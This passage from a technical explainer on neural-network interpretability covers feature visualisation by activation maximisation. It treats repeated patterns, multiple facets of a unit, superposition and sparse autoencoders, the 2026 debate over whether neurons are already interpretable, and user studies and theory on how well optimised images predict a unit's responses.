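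Sometimes the image repeats a pattern because repetition is part of what the unit responds to, as with a unit that responds to mesh or gravel. In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) studied a transformer from the image-and-text model CLIP. The optimised image for one of its features showed a crowd of people, but the photographs that activated the feature most also contained many copies of other objects. This suggested that the number of objects mattered more than their type. A viewer who saw only the optimised image could easily have thought the feature responds to people.

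A jumble of parts may also reflect a real weakness in how convnets recognise objects. Ghiasi and colleagues cite earlier evidence that convnets rely heavily on texture. In their own test, they removed high frequencies from ImageNet photographs, and the accuracy of ResNets fell much further than that of transformers. If the ostrich logit depends mainly on feathers and skin, scattered patches of them can raise it almost as much as a whole ostrich.

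According to Nguyen and colleagues, some researchers had concluded from unrecognisable images with high class scores that networks learn only a few telling details of each class and ignore its overall structure. Nguyen and colleagues disagreed because their own optimised images showed whole objects in suitable surroundings. However, they had started many of those images from an average of real photographs, which already supplied a rough layout. Their images show that a coherent object can excite a class unit strongly, but not that the unit would respond much less to the same parts in the wrong arrangement. Rearranging the parts of real photographs and measuring the logit would test that more directly.

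Deconvnet projections avoid most of this ambiguity because the switches put each part back where it was in the photograph. Even if the input is 1,0,1,0,1,0, projecting the third position's activation through the edge filter gives a single edge, 0,0,1,−1,0,0. When a projection contains a repeated pattern, such as a mesh, the repetition usually comes from the photograph.

### How to get a single copy

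The simplest remedy is to optimise one neuron instead of the whole channel. This works well for units with small receptive fields. For deeper units, Zipser's results show that the choice of position can change the image completely, so one position may not represent the channel. Another option is to optimise the maximum over positions, but this doesn't penalise extra copies of the pattern.

Nguyen and colleagues kept the class unit as the target and changed where the image could develop. They had noticed in preliminary experiments that very strong smoothing produced a single, blurry object in the centre. Their *centre-biased* method starts with such an object and sharpens it in five phases:

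1. Phases 1 to 3 take 150 steps each. The smoothing becomes weaker from phase to phase, and the step size falls from 11 to 6 to 1, so that new fragments have less chance to form. The image grows from 227 to 327 pixels across, while the network always processes a crop of 227 pixels taken from near the centre.
2. Phase 4 takes 30 steps and changes only the middle of the image, using the central 127×127 pixels of each gradient.
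3. Phase 5 takes 10 steps and lets the crops fall anywhere, to even out the sharpness between the centre and the edges.

The resulting images had far fewer duplicated fragments. For "milk can", the method produced one can with no relevant setting around it. Starting from an average of 15 milk-can photographs produced a can on a table. Nguyen and colleagues judged the results by eye, but they chose the classes to match pictures in earlier papers rather than to show their own best results. They also say the method does not guarantee a single object.

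A centre bias favours images with one object in the middle, like many ImageNet photographs. This makes the picture easier to read, but a single centred object in it is then no evidence that the unit responds more strongly to that layout than to others.

In *Plug-In Inversion*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) use a similar idea for several kinds of network. They attribute the scattering of content towards the edges to the networks' shift invariance. Their method first optimises a small patch, then repeatedly enlarges it and adds a border of random noise. For an image 224 pixels wide, the patch starts at 28 pixels and reaches full size after seven stages of 400 steps. Without the gradual enlargement, their example image for the class "jay" split the bird at the edges of the frame.

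Plug-In Inversion also compares its full method with DeepDream, an earlier method that penalises large pixel values and total variation. When the images were made from a vision transformer, other classifiers identified the intended class in 77.0% of Plug-In Inversion's images and 35.2% of DeepDream's. For a network without convolution or attention, the figures were 49.2% and 51.3%. The full method also changes the colours at random during optimisation, so these results do not show how much the centring contributed.

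VITAL matches the activations of real images. It sorts the activations before comparing them, so it controls how many are strong but not where they occur. It can therefore remove surplus copies of a pattern and still put the remaining parts in the wrong places. Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that VITAL, like the methods they compared it with, has difficulty with complex spatial arrangements.

Some regularisers may make repetition worse. If MACO's small random crops fall all over the frame, many will miss a single small object in the middle, so an image with several copies will score higher. Fel and colleagues mention repeated patterns as a common problem and use a mask to fade out areas that received little gradient during optimisation. This can hide a meaningless background, but a copy that raises the activation receives a large gradient, so it stays visible. In their user study, adding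 the mask did not significantly change how well participants predicted a network's responses.

### Vision transformers

A vision transformer has no filter sliding over the image, but its visualisations can still repeat a pattern because it applies the same weights to every patch. It also adds a *position embedding* to each patch, a list of numbers that marks where the patch came from. Shifting the image by a whole patch therefore moves the same content to another token, with a different embedding. The network can learn to treat the two positions alike or differently.

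In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi and colleagues found that features stay tied to their place in the image through most of the network, even though attention lets every patch influence every other. One feature in layer 5 responded to almost all the gravel patches in a photograph and to none of the patches that contained a lizard. The transformer had learned something close to the local behaviour built into convolution. To visualise such a feature, they maximised the sum of its activations over all patches, which again rewards an image that excites the feature everywhere.

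The last layer mixes the patches together, much as average pooling does. Ghiasi and colleagues showed this by applying the final classifier to single patch tokens instead of the special token it was trained on. Accuracy on ImageNet was 75.75% on average and 80.16% for the best patch position, compared with 84.20% for the special token. Since information from the whole frame reaches the class logit, copies of a pattern in different places can all contribute to it.

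The published images show repetition, though not in every case. Using MACO or the Fourier method, Görgün and colleagues found highly repetitive patterns in class images from both the convnet ResNet50 and a vision transformer. In Zhu and Cangelosi's comparison, images from the small convnet MobileNet showed clusters of ladybirds or butterflies, while the transformer's class images were more diffuse. Images from the transformer's first two layers, however, consisted of periodic dots, lines and stripes.

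*Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition* (2026) describes a similar change with depth in a transformer that applies one block 12 times. For the three neurons it tracks across these steps, the optimised images were mostly periodic and texture-like early on and more structured later, although every step used the same weights.

Repetition therefore does not require convolution. The sum over positions could be the main cause, but the results do not separate its effect from that of the architecture. Ghiasi and colleagues, like Zhu and Cangelosi, combined a feature's activations across all tokens, and neither team compared the result with an image optimised for a single token.

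## Does one image show everything a unit responds to?

An optimised image is one input that strongly excites a unit, but the same unit may also respond to inputs that look quite different. Researchers call these different kinds of input the unit's *facets*. A "bell pepper" unit, for example, has to respond to red and green peppers, whole or cut open. Gradient ascent climbs from its starting point to one peak, so a single run shows one facet or an unplanned mixture of several.

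### A unit with two peaks

Suppose an image has two pixels and a fixed norm of 1, and a unit computes:

h(x) = ReLU(x₁) + 2·ReLU(−x₁)

The unit responds when x₁ is positive, and twice as strongly when x₁ is negative by the same amount. It ignores x₂.

If the search starts with x₁ above zero, the gradient is (1, 0) and the image moves towards (1, 0), where the activation is 1. If it starts with x₁ below zero, the gradient is (−2, 0) and the image moves towards (−1, 0), where the activation is 2. With a step size of 0.5, a start at (0.6, 0.8) leads to (1.1, 0.8), which rescales to about (0.81, 0.59). A start at (−0.6, 0.8) leads to (−1.6, 0.8), which rescales to about (−0.89, 0.45). Gradient ascent does not move the image from the lower peak to the higher one, because the activation would first have to fall to zero at x₁ = 0.

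Anyone who runs both searches but displays only the image with the highest activation will show (−1, 0). A viewer would conclude that the unit detects a negative first pixel, although a positive one also activates it.

Running more searches does not always help. Erhan and colleagues kept the best of nine runs, but they drew every starting pixel value between 0 and 1. On this unit, all nine runs would start with x₁ positive and end at the lower peak, and their agreement would wrongly suggest that there was only one peak.

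### Changes that a unit ignores

Zeiler and Fergus objected that an optimised image gives no information about a unit's invariances, the changes to an input that leave the unit's response the same.

*Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (Cadena, Weis and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem with two kinds of cell in the visual cortex. A simple cell responds to stripes of a certain width and angle only if the bright bars fall in the right places. A complex cell responds to the same stripes wherever the bars fall, so it is invariant to their phase.

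The standard model of a complex cell adds the squared responses of two striped filters that are a quarter of a cycle apart. For stripes with phase φ, the responses are proportional to cos φ and sin φ. Since cos²φ + sin²φ = 1, the activation is the same at every phase. Gradient ascent from different starting images can then produce stripes at different phases, which would reveal this invariance.

A less regular model, which pools several simple cells, responds slightly more to one phase than to the others, although its activation stays above 80% of the maximum at every phase. When Cadena and colleagues optimised six images for this model, four ended at the best phase. The resulting picture is a single striped patch, as it would be for a simple cell, so it doesn't show the main difference between the two cells, which is that this one responds strongly at every phase.

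### Starting from clusters of real images

One way to find more facets is to start the search from different kinds of photograph. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen and colleagues did this for the class units of CaffeNet:

1. Run the roughly 1,300 training photographs of a class through the network and record the 4,096 activations of the layer below the class scores.
2. Reduce each list of activations to two numbers, which places similar photographs close together on a map.
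3. Divide the map into ten clusters.
4. Average the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster.
5. Run activation maximisation from each average.

For the "grocery store" unit, the images included rows of produce, a scene with a cashier and a shopfront seen from the car park. Those for the "movie theater" unit showed both rows of seats and the outside of the building. For units inside the network, Nguyen and colleagues clustered the 1,000 validation images or patches that activated each unit most. They saw no clear facets in the first two layers. From the third layer upwards, the differences between facets grew from small changes in pose and colour to entirely different objects.

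Some of the differences between the final images may come from the averaged photographs rather than the unit. The researcher also chooses the number of clusters, and with ten clusters the method will produce ten pictures even for a unit with one facet. Nguyen and colleagues leave open how to find the true number of facets.

However, the search redraws much of the image. Starting from a blend of two ostrich photographs, it usually produced one of the two kinds of scene, with a different number of ostriches, rather than a hybrid. For the "fishing reel" unit, it added more fish but no reels to a photograph of a fish on grass, which suggests that fish raise the score for that class.

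The method can also miss some facets of what a unit responds to. For one hidden unit, starting images of a white photocopier and a truck both turned into the same yellow dog. A stuffed pepper turned into a whole one, perhaps because the unit does not respond to stuffing, or because whole peppers are so common in the training data that most starting images lead to them.

### Requiring the images to differ

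Instead of choosing different starting points, one can optimise several images together and reward them for being different. *Feature Visualization* adds a *diversity term* to the objective:

maximise Σₐ h(xₐ) − λ Σₐ Σ_{b≠a} cos(Gₐ, G_b)

Here λ sets the strength of the term, and Gₐ is the Gram matrix, a table with an entry for every pair of channels in a layer. Each entry is the product of the two channels' activations at each position, summed over all positions. The table records which patterns occur together but not where they occur. The cosine is 1 when two tables have entries in the same proportions and 0 when the products of their corresponding entries sum to zero.

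Suppose a layer has two channels and only one position. An image with activations (1, 0) has the table (1, 0, 0, 0), and one with activations (1, 1) has the table (1, 1, 1, 1). The cosine between the two tables is 0.5. If the second image had activations (0, 1) instead, the cosine would be 0, so the diversity term would favour that image over the (1, 1) image if both excited the unit equally well.

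In one example, a single optimised image showed two eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested that the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. Images made with the diversity term included some without eyes and one with upward-curving edges. From these images, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert concluded that the unit responds mostly to fur texture. The dataset images that excited the unit supported this. One was a spoon with a texture and colour similar to dog fur.

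*Feature Visualization* warns that the diversity term, by pushing the images to differ, can also add details unrelated to the unit, such as eyes. It may also divide a feature unnaturally. For a unit that responds to balls, the images showed several types of ball but did not separate footballs from golf or tennis balls as cleanly as clusters of photographs might.

Cadena and colleagues put a limit on how much activation the search may give up for variety. Their objective for a batch of images is:

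maximise Σᵢ h(xᵢ) + α Σᵢ log P(xᵢ) + λ min d(xᵢ, xⱼ)

P is a model of natural images, and d is the distance between two images, measured in the activations of the preceding convolutional layer. The objective uses the smallest distance between any two images because the average can be high even when many are identical. For example, if six images of stripes consist of three copies at one phase and three at the opposite phase, the average distance is large but the smallest is zero. Raising the smallest distance spreads the images around the whole cycle of phases.

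They tried a range of λ values and kept the largest that left the average activation above 90% of the maximum. They also optimised single neurons instead of whole feature maps, because summing over positions would make every unit look invariant to shifts.

In one layer of VGG-19, a convnet trained on ImageNet, this increased the smallest distance between images by a factor of 2 to 100, depending on the unit. All 256 units in the layer were more invariant than those in a network with random weights, so the invariance came from training. One unit responded to a dark grid on a lighter background, whatever its position or angle. Another responded to a circular shape in the lower half of its receptive field, in various colours and sizes.

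This method can miss the lower peak of the two-peaked unit. A batch with one image on each peak has an average activation of 1.5, which is 75% of the maximum, so the 90% rule excludes it. The search could instead return (−0.9, 0.44) and (−0.9, −0.44), both with an activation of 1.8. These images correctly show that x₂ can vary, but they don't show the lower peak. A viewer might also think that the unit responds to a bright or dark second pixel, when it merely stays active when one is present.

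Real photographs have an advantage here because researchers can look at those that activate a unit weakly as well as those that activate it most strongly. *Feature Visualization* recommends dataset examples partly for this reason.

### Units that respond to unrelated things

The facets in these examples mostly belong to one idea, such as balls or grocery stores. The facets of some other units seem to share no single idea. The best-known such unit is unit 55 in InceptionV1's mixed4e layer. When Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used the diversity term on it, they obtained cats, foxes and cars. They took this as a sign that single neurons may be the wrong units for understanding a network.

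Researchers call a neuron *polysemantic* if it responds to several unrelated things. Nguyen and colleagues found a possible example in CaffeNet, a unit whose optimised image combined a scuba diver and a turtle. Its 15 top-activating images also included whales and sharks. Nguyen's team suggested "something underwater" as a description but could not tell, even from deconvnet projections, whether the unit had learned that idea or mixed several separate ones.

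The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is *superposition*. According to this hypothesis, a network that has to represent more concepts than it has neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. A concept then corresponds to a direction in the layer's activations rather than to a single neuron.

Early evidence was mixed on whether single neurons are more interpretable than random combinations of neurons. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that single neurons in vision models seemed no more interpretable. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert also found many random combinations interpretable, but single neurons were interpretable more often.

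### Visualising the features of a sparse autoencoder

If concepts correspond to directions, one needs a way to find the right directions. A sparse autoencoder learns them from a layer's activations, a. In a common form, it computes a list of feature activations, z, and tries to reconstruct a from it:

z = ReLU(Ea + b), â = Dz

Training adjusts E, b and D to minimise ‖a − â‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ. The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second keeps most features at zero for each image. To visualise feature i, one maximises zᵢ by passing the gradient back through the autoencoder and then the network to the pixels.

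Suppose one unit responds to both cats and cars, a second only to cats and a third only to cars. A cat photograph gives the activations (1, 1, 0) and a car photograph gives (1, 0, 1). A feature that adds the first two activations and subtracts the third has the value 2 for the cat and 0 for the car. Maximising the first unit could produce an image of either object, but maximising this feature favours a cat.

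In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on the final pooled activations of ResNet-18, a convnet fine-tuned on ten ImageNet classes. One feature was active mainly for golf balls. Starting from noise, activation maximisation produced round shapes, then objects with a golf ball's texture.

Flovik also tested features by editing the network. Weakening the weights associated with the "church" feature reduced accuracy on churches to almost zero and had little effect on other classes. This is stronger evidence than a recognisable picture, because it shows that the network's answers depend on the feature.

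Golf balls and churches are easy cases because each is one of the network's only ten classes. Another of Flovik's features responded to towers, and its top-activating images included both churches and old, column-shaped petrol pumps. Suppressing this feature reduced accuracy on petrol pumps but hardly affected churches, which the network could recognise in other ways. A sparse feature can therefore also have several facets, and one optimised image may not show them all.

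Park, Kang and colleagues applied the method to microscope images of nerve cells in *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026). They trained a convnet on over 100,000 images of cells grown from healthy people and people with Parkinson's disease. Some of its feature maps responded to both mitochondria and lysosomes, which are different structures inside cells, while features from the autoencoder isolated particular structures. Optimised images for these features resembled known arrangements, such as mitochondria and lysosomes clustered around the nucleus, and Park and colleagues took this as confirmation.

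The autoencoder that produced these cleaner features left 72% of the variation in the layer's activations unexplained, although a simple classifier using its features was still 88.2% accurate, compared with 90.3% for the original activations. Pictures of these features may therefore be clear but still leave out much of what the layer represents.

The number of features is also a choice. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* (2023) describes it as a way to adjust resolution, with a small set giving a coarse view of the model and a large set a finer one. Whether red and green peppers are two features or two facets of one feature can depend on the number chosen.

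### Are single neurons the right thing to visualise?

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire who had helped to popularise superposition, argued that the field had misread its evidence. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* contends that neurons are mostly understandable and that researchers can study them directly, without first training an autoencoder.

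Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (2026), a Chinese news article about the essay, reports that Cammarata now sees the cat-and-car unit as a detector of V shapes. Pointed fox faces, the fronts of cars, flames and V-shaped jets of water from a fireboat excite it, while round faces, balls and wheels inhibit it. Cammarata reached this view by keeping the optimisation closer to the activations that real images produce, and by examining what inhibits the unit as well as what excites it. On this account, the older images contained traces of whiskers and fur because ImageNet has so many pictures of cats and dogs.

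If so, the cats, foxes and cars were facets of one feature, which viewers had named after the objects instead of their shared shape. The flames and water jets are good evidence for this, since they are neither animals nor vehicles. But viewers can easily find some shape that a given set of pictures shares. A stricter test would fix the description first, then measure the unit's response to plain V shapes and to cat faces with the V removed.

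Cammarata accepts that the last layers of InceptionV1 are messy and attributes this to its architecture. After changes to the architecture, with the same training data and model size, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. In another experiment that Leiphone describes, Cammarata cut one layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. Each of the ten neurons covered a broader but coherent category, such as curves and rings, rather than the jumble that superposition would predict.

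The rest of the dispute is mainly about language models, where the equivalent units are the neurons in a transformer's fully connected blocks. Counting positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. Cammarata notes that the figures depend on how weak an activation one still considers and on what counts as one job.

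Other work supports parts of this. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. They could use these descriptions to produce text that excited the neurons more than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words). This resembles activation maximisation, but uses a description instead of the gradient. They also found some neurons that were genuinely polysemantic.

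Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons a model needs for each token to keep its predictions almost unchanged. As the Gemma 3 models increased in size, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even readable neurons may therefore be too numerous for a person to inspect one by one, though the measurement does not test whether each neuron has one job.

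Part of the disagreement comes from judging neurons by what excites them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what each neuron contributes to a language model's output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron was excited by texts with little in common, some about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and others about the author of the fourth Gospel, but it contributed the name "John" in both cases. The 1% figure counts only concepts contributed at the same moment, so a neuron could still have different uses in different contexts.

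Activation maximisation shows only what excites a unit, so it cannot reveal what the unit's signals contribute to later in the network. Leiphone describes a group of units in InceptionV1 whose optimised images had shown dogs, which are far more common than cars in the training set. Cammarata traced gradients and cut connections, and found that the units respond to symmetrical objects facing the camera and that their signals feed into the recognition of both dogs and cars.

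## How well do the images predict behaviour on real photographs?

Anyone who trusted the dog pictures that Cammarata reinterpreted would have wrongly predicted that those units would not respond to a car seen from the front. Researchers can measure how common such mistakes are by showing people a unit's feature visualisations and asking them to predict its response to new photographs.

### Choosing between two photographs

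Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran the first such test on feature maps inside a network, in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They used InceptionV1 and followed the method from *Feature Visualization*, optimising each image to maximise the average activation of a feature map.

In each trial, participants saw one photograph that activated the feature map very strongly and one that hardly activated it. They had to pick the one with the stronger activation. Most trials also showed reference images, nine on one side of the screen that activated the map very strongly and nine on the other that activated it very weakly. The references were either all optimised images or all photographs.

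The first experiment had ten participants. They were right in 82 ± 4% of trials with optimised images and 92 ± 2% with photographs (margins are two standard errors). Guessing would give 50%, and participants did little better than that without any reference images. The optimised images therefore gave people information about the feature maps, but the photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had included only as a simple baseline, gave them more. Participants were also more confident with photographs and answered about 3.7 seconds faster.

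A second experiment, with 23 people, varied the number of reference images:

| Reference images | Correct with optimised images | Correct with photographs |
|---|---|---|
| One with a high activation | 65 ± 5% | 73 ± 4% |
| Nine with high and nine with low activations | 72 ± 4% | 91 ± 3% |

The extra images added 18 percentage points for photographs but 7 for optimised images. This may be because a single photograph contains many irrelevant things, and a viewer who sees nine can look for what they share. The second row repeats the first experiment, where optimised images scored 82% instead of 72%, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

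About half of the factors one might expect to matter made little difference. People with experience of convnets or feature visualisation did not do significantly better than lay people. Participants also did not do significantly better on feature maps chosen for their clear pictures than on randomly selected ones, which is some reassurance that published examples are not wildly unrepresentative. But with so few participants, the experiments could have missed modest differences.

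The query photographs were among those that activated each map most or least strongly, which is the easiest case. Borowski and colleagues chose them to test how helpful the images could be at best, and they warn that the results may not hold for less extreme photographs.

The design may also favour photographs as references. If a feature map responds to dogs' faces, the reference photographs and the correct answer will all show dogs. A participant can then match dog to dog without knowing whether the map responds to the face, the fur or the ears. Borowski and colleagues reply that these methods are mainly meant to explain how units behave on natural images. That is a good reason to test people on photographs, but a correct choice still does not show that the participant understood what excited the map.

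### Which part of the photograph matters?

*Feature Visualization* argues that optimisation isolates the causes of a unit's response. If so, optimised images should help people most when they have to identify the part of a photograph that excites the unit.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) by covering parts of photographs. They took a photograph that strongly excited a unit of InceptionV1 and made two copies, each with a plain 90×90-pixel square over a different area. They placed the square to make the unit's activation as low as possible in one copy and as high as possible in the other. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation. Someone who knows that a unit responds to dogs' eyes, for example, should choose the copy in which the eyes are still visible.

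Each of five groups of 50 crowd workers saw a different kind of reference image, and two of the researchers also did the task under all five conditions:

| Reference images | Crowd workers correct | Researchers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nine optimised images | 67% | 69% |
| Nine top-activating photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Four optimised images and five photographs | 67% | 68% |
| Nine photographs, blurred except for the most important patch | 66% | 70% |
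| None | 60% | 62% |

Optimised images helped the crowd workers, but no more than photographs did. Simple rules that use no reference images were nearly as accurate as the workers. Always choosing the copy that left the main object visible was right 63% of the time, and so was always choosing the copy where the square covered the plainer area. The researchers who designed the task did only slightly better than the workers, so carelessness cannot explain the low scores.

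The task itself is part of the difficulty. A square of fixed size may cover only part of the feature, or a lot of the area around it, and participants tended to do better when the two copies had very different activations. Performance also varied widely between units, which the averages don't show. People did well on a unit that seemed to respond to a yellow and black pattern but were close to guessing on many others.

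Photographs no longer outperformed optimised images in this test, which fits the idea that participants in the earlier test had partly matched photographs by their general content. But optimised images did not outperform photographs either, even though the task should have suited them.

Later experiments suggest that how the images are made matters. Fel and colleagues used the same kind of task in their user study, and MACO's images helped participants more than images made with the 2017 recipe. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that participants who saw the 2017-style images did not do significantly better than those who saw none. The poor results in 2021 may therefore be partly due to the recipe. But no group in this experiment saw top-activating photographs, so it does not show whether MACO's images would have helped more than those photographs. The vision transformer was the hardest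 network to interpret. Görgün and colleagues also designed their user study to test whether the images help people predict the effect of covering part of an image, and VITAL scored best.

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), participants either click where they expect a feature to appear in a new image or describe the feature in words. These tasks are closer to how a researcher would use the pictures than choosing between two squares is. But participants see a feature visualisation, top-activating images and heatmaps of those images together, so their scores cannot be used to tell how much the visualisation contributes.

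### Other networks and less extreme photographs

All the units in the two early studies came from InceptionV1, a network from 2014 on which researchers had developed much of the method. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the task of choosing between two photographs with units from nine networks. The smallest was InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, and the largest had 89 million. Some had been trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. More than 1,900 crowd workers judged 767 units, with about 30 workers per unit.

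With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and the most modern ones were slightly harder. Photographs helped more than optimised images in every network the researchers tested with both. They made no optimised images for the two vision transformers because they did not think there was a generally accepted method.

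The optimised images were more helpful for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes than for an ordinary one. This fits the earlier explanation that noise in optimised images comes from the same weakness as adversarial examples. Even for the adversarially trained network, photographs were far more helpful.

These comparisons may be somewhat unfair to the newer networks. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the number of optimisation steps and the strength of the diversity term for each network, but took other settings from work on InceptionV1.

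They also made the task harder for two of the networks by using query photographs from around the 99th percentile of a unit's activations instead of the very top. These photographs still excite the unit strongly, since only about 12,000 of ImageNet's 1.2 million training photographs would excite it more. Yet accuracy with optimised images fell almost to 50%, and accuracy with photographs also dropped sharply. Units that were easy to interpret in the original task were not always easy to interpret in the harder one.

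A unit may respond strongly to one thing and moderately to another, in which case the references would show the wrong thing for the harder queries. Zimmermann and colleagues checked this by plotting each unit's activations over the dataset. The distributions had a single peak and tapered off smoothly, with no separate group of very strong responses, so the researchers expected the moderate responses to have the same causes as the strongest. But a smooth distribution is weak evidence for this, because a unit with several facets could also produce one if its responses to them overlapped.

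Whatever the reason, this result limits what we can infer from the images about ordinary use, because most photographs excite a unit far less than those at the 99th percentile. People can learn from optimised images to recognise the photographs that excite a unit most, but there is little evidence that they can predict its response to the rest.

### Replacing the participants with a program

Testing the roughly 7,000 units of InceptionV1 with human participants in this way would cost about 25,000 dollars. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaced the participants with DreamSim, a model that estimates how similar two images look to people.

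The program first computes how similar each query photograph is, on average, to the strongly activating references and to the weakly activating ones. It subtracts the second number from the first, which gives Δ₊ for the query with the high activation and Δ₋ for the one with the low activation. The probability of a correct choice is then:

p = σ(α(Δ₊ − Δ₋))

Here σ is the sigmoid, and α is a constant the researchers set using a small part of the human data. In a made-up example, the first query has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong references and 0.2 to the weak ones, so Δ₊ = 0.4. The second has similarities of 0.3 and 0.4, so Δ₋ = −0.1. The difference, 0.5, is positive, so the program favours the right answer. A unit's score is the average of p over 20 such pairs.

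These scores had a correlation of 0.80 with people's accuracy on the same units. Because people's answers are noisy, even a perfect score would reach a correlation of only about 0.82. The researchers then took units from two networks that nobody had yet tested and used the program to choose the ones it predicted would be easiest and hardest. In a new experiment with 236 people, participants did much better on the easy units than on the hard ones.

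The program only measures how much the images resemble one another, without working out what any unit detects. Since this is enough to predict which units people find easy, people may often be doing something similar, matching the query to the references by general appearance. If so, a high score in this task shows that a unit's extreme photographs look alike, but not that people know why those photographs activate the unit.

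With the program, Zimmermann and colleagues compared over 70 million units in 835 networks. InceptionV1 had the highest average score. More accurate classifiers tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. During training, a ResNet-50's score rose steeply in the first pass through the data, then declined as its accuracy improved. The researchers suggest that the network starts with simple detectors, for colours and basic shapes, and later replaces them with more complex ones. In a first comparison, features from two kinds of sparse autoencoder did not score consistently higher than the original units.

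The main results used photographs as references because photographs had worked best with people. The results therefore show how interpretable the units are from their top-activating images. An optimised image may be more or less helpful for the same unit.

### Do optimised images and photographs activate the same units?

The results of a test with people depend on the viewers as well as the images. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test that needs no viewers. Photographs of cats share features, such as paws, so they should excite many of the same units in a network. If an optimised image for the class "cat" shows the features the network responds to in photographs of cats, it should excite those units too.

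They made ten optimised images for each of ten randomly chosen ImageNet classes, using InceptionV1 and the method from *Feature Visualization*. At each layer, they compared the activations for these images with the activations for photographs of the same class. Their measure was the rank correlation, which compares the order of the activations from weakest to strongest and ignores their exact values. They then rescaled it:

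score = (r_opt − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff)

Here r_opt is the average correlation between optimised images and photographs of the same class, r_same is the average between two photographs of the same class, and r_diff is the average between photographs of different classes. The score is 1 if an optimised image resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble each other, and 0 if it resembles them no more than a photograph of another class does. For example, if r_opt were 0.35, r_same 0.5 and r_diff 0.3 (made-up numbers), the score would be 0.25.

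The score was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network, so in the middle layers an optimised image for "cat" was about as similar to a photograph of a cat as a photograph of a pizza would be. The score rose only in the last third, where some rise is expected because each image had been optimised to excite a unit in the final layer. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

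Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. They accept that an optimised image might differ from photographs in low-level features such as edges and colours. But in the middle layers, where *Feature Visualization* describes units for parts of objects, the images should resemble photographs if they show how the network represents the class.

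To check whether optimised images score low simply because they look unfamiliar, the researchers tested photographs from two other datasets, one of which contains only objects outside the ImageNet classes. Within each dataset, two photographs of the same class had much more similar activations than an optimised image and an ImageNet photograph, except in the last few layers. A moderate change in the kind of photograph is therefore not enough to explain the low scores, though optimised images may be much further from ordinary photographs than either dataset is.

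The layout of the images could also have lowered the scores. The correlation covers every position in every feature map, so it depends on where a pattern appears as well as whether it appears. Two photographs with a cat near the middle may match in layout, while an optimised image with ears and paws scattered across the frame does not. Averaging each feature map over its positions before comparing would show how much layout affects the scores.

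An image can also pass the test and still mislead. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a network trained on photographs in which every cow stands on grass. A unit might respond only to the grass, but a realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass because it would excite the same units as the photographs. Regularisers that make images more natural could therefore improve the score without making the images more accurate.

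### What the highest and lowest points leave open

Geirhos and colleagues also asked what anyone could infer from even a perfectly optimised image. In their mathematical version of the problem, the viewer receives the inputs that give a unit its highest and lowest activations, along with both activation values, and must predict the unit's activation for some other input.

A simple example (not from the paper) shows the difficulty. Suppose an image has two pixels with values between 0 and 1, and two units compute:

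f(x) = 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂

g(x) = 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂

Units f and g both have their highest activation, 1, when both pixels are fully bright, and their lowest, 0, when both are black, so their visualisations are identical. But for the image (1, 0), with only the first pixel bright, f gives 0.9 and g gives 0.1. A viewer who sees only the visualisations cannot tell which unit produced them, or whether its activation for this image is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Any prediction will be wrong by at least 0.4 for one of the units.

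Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, no method of predicting a unit's activation from its visualisations can guarantee a smaller maximum error than always guessing halfway between the highest and lowest activations. That guess is never wrong by more than half the range. For any unit and any prediction method, there is another possible unit with the same visualisations for which the method is wrong by at least half the range on some input.

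Knowing more about the unit usually does not help. The same result holds if the viewer knows that the activation never falls when a pixel becomes brighter, as with both f and g. Exact prediction is guaranteed only for constant functions and straight-line functions of a single input.

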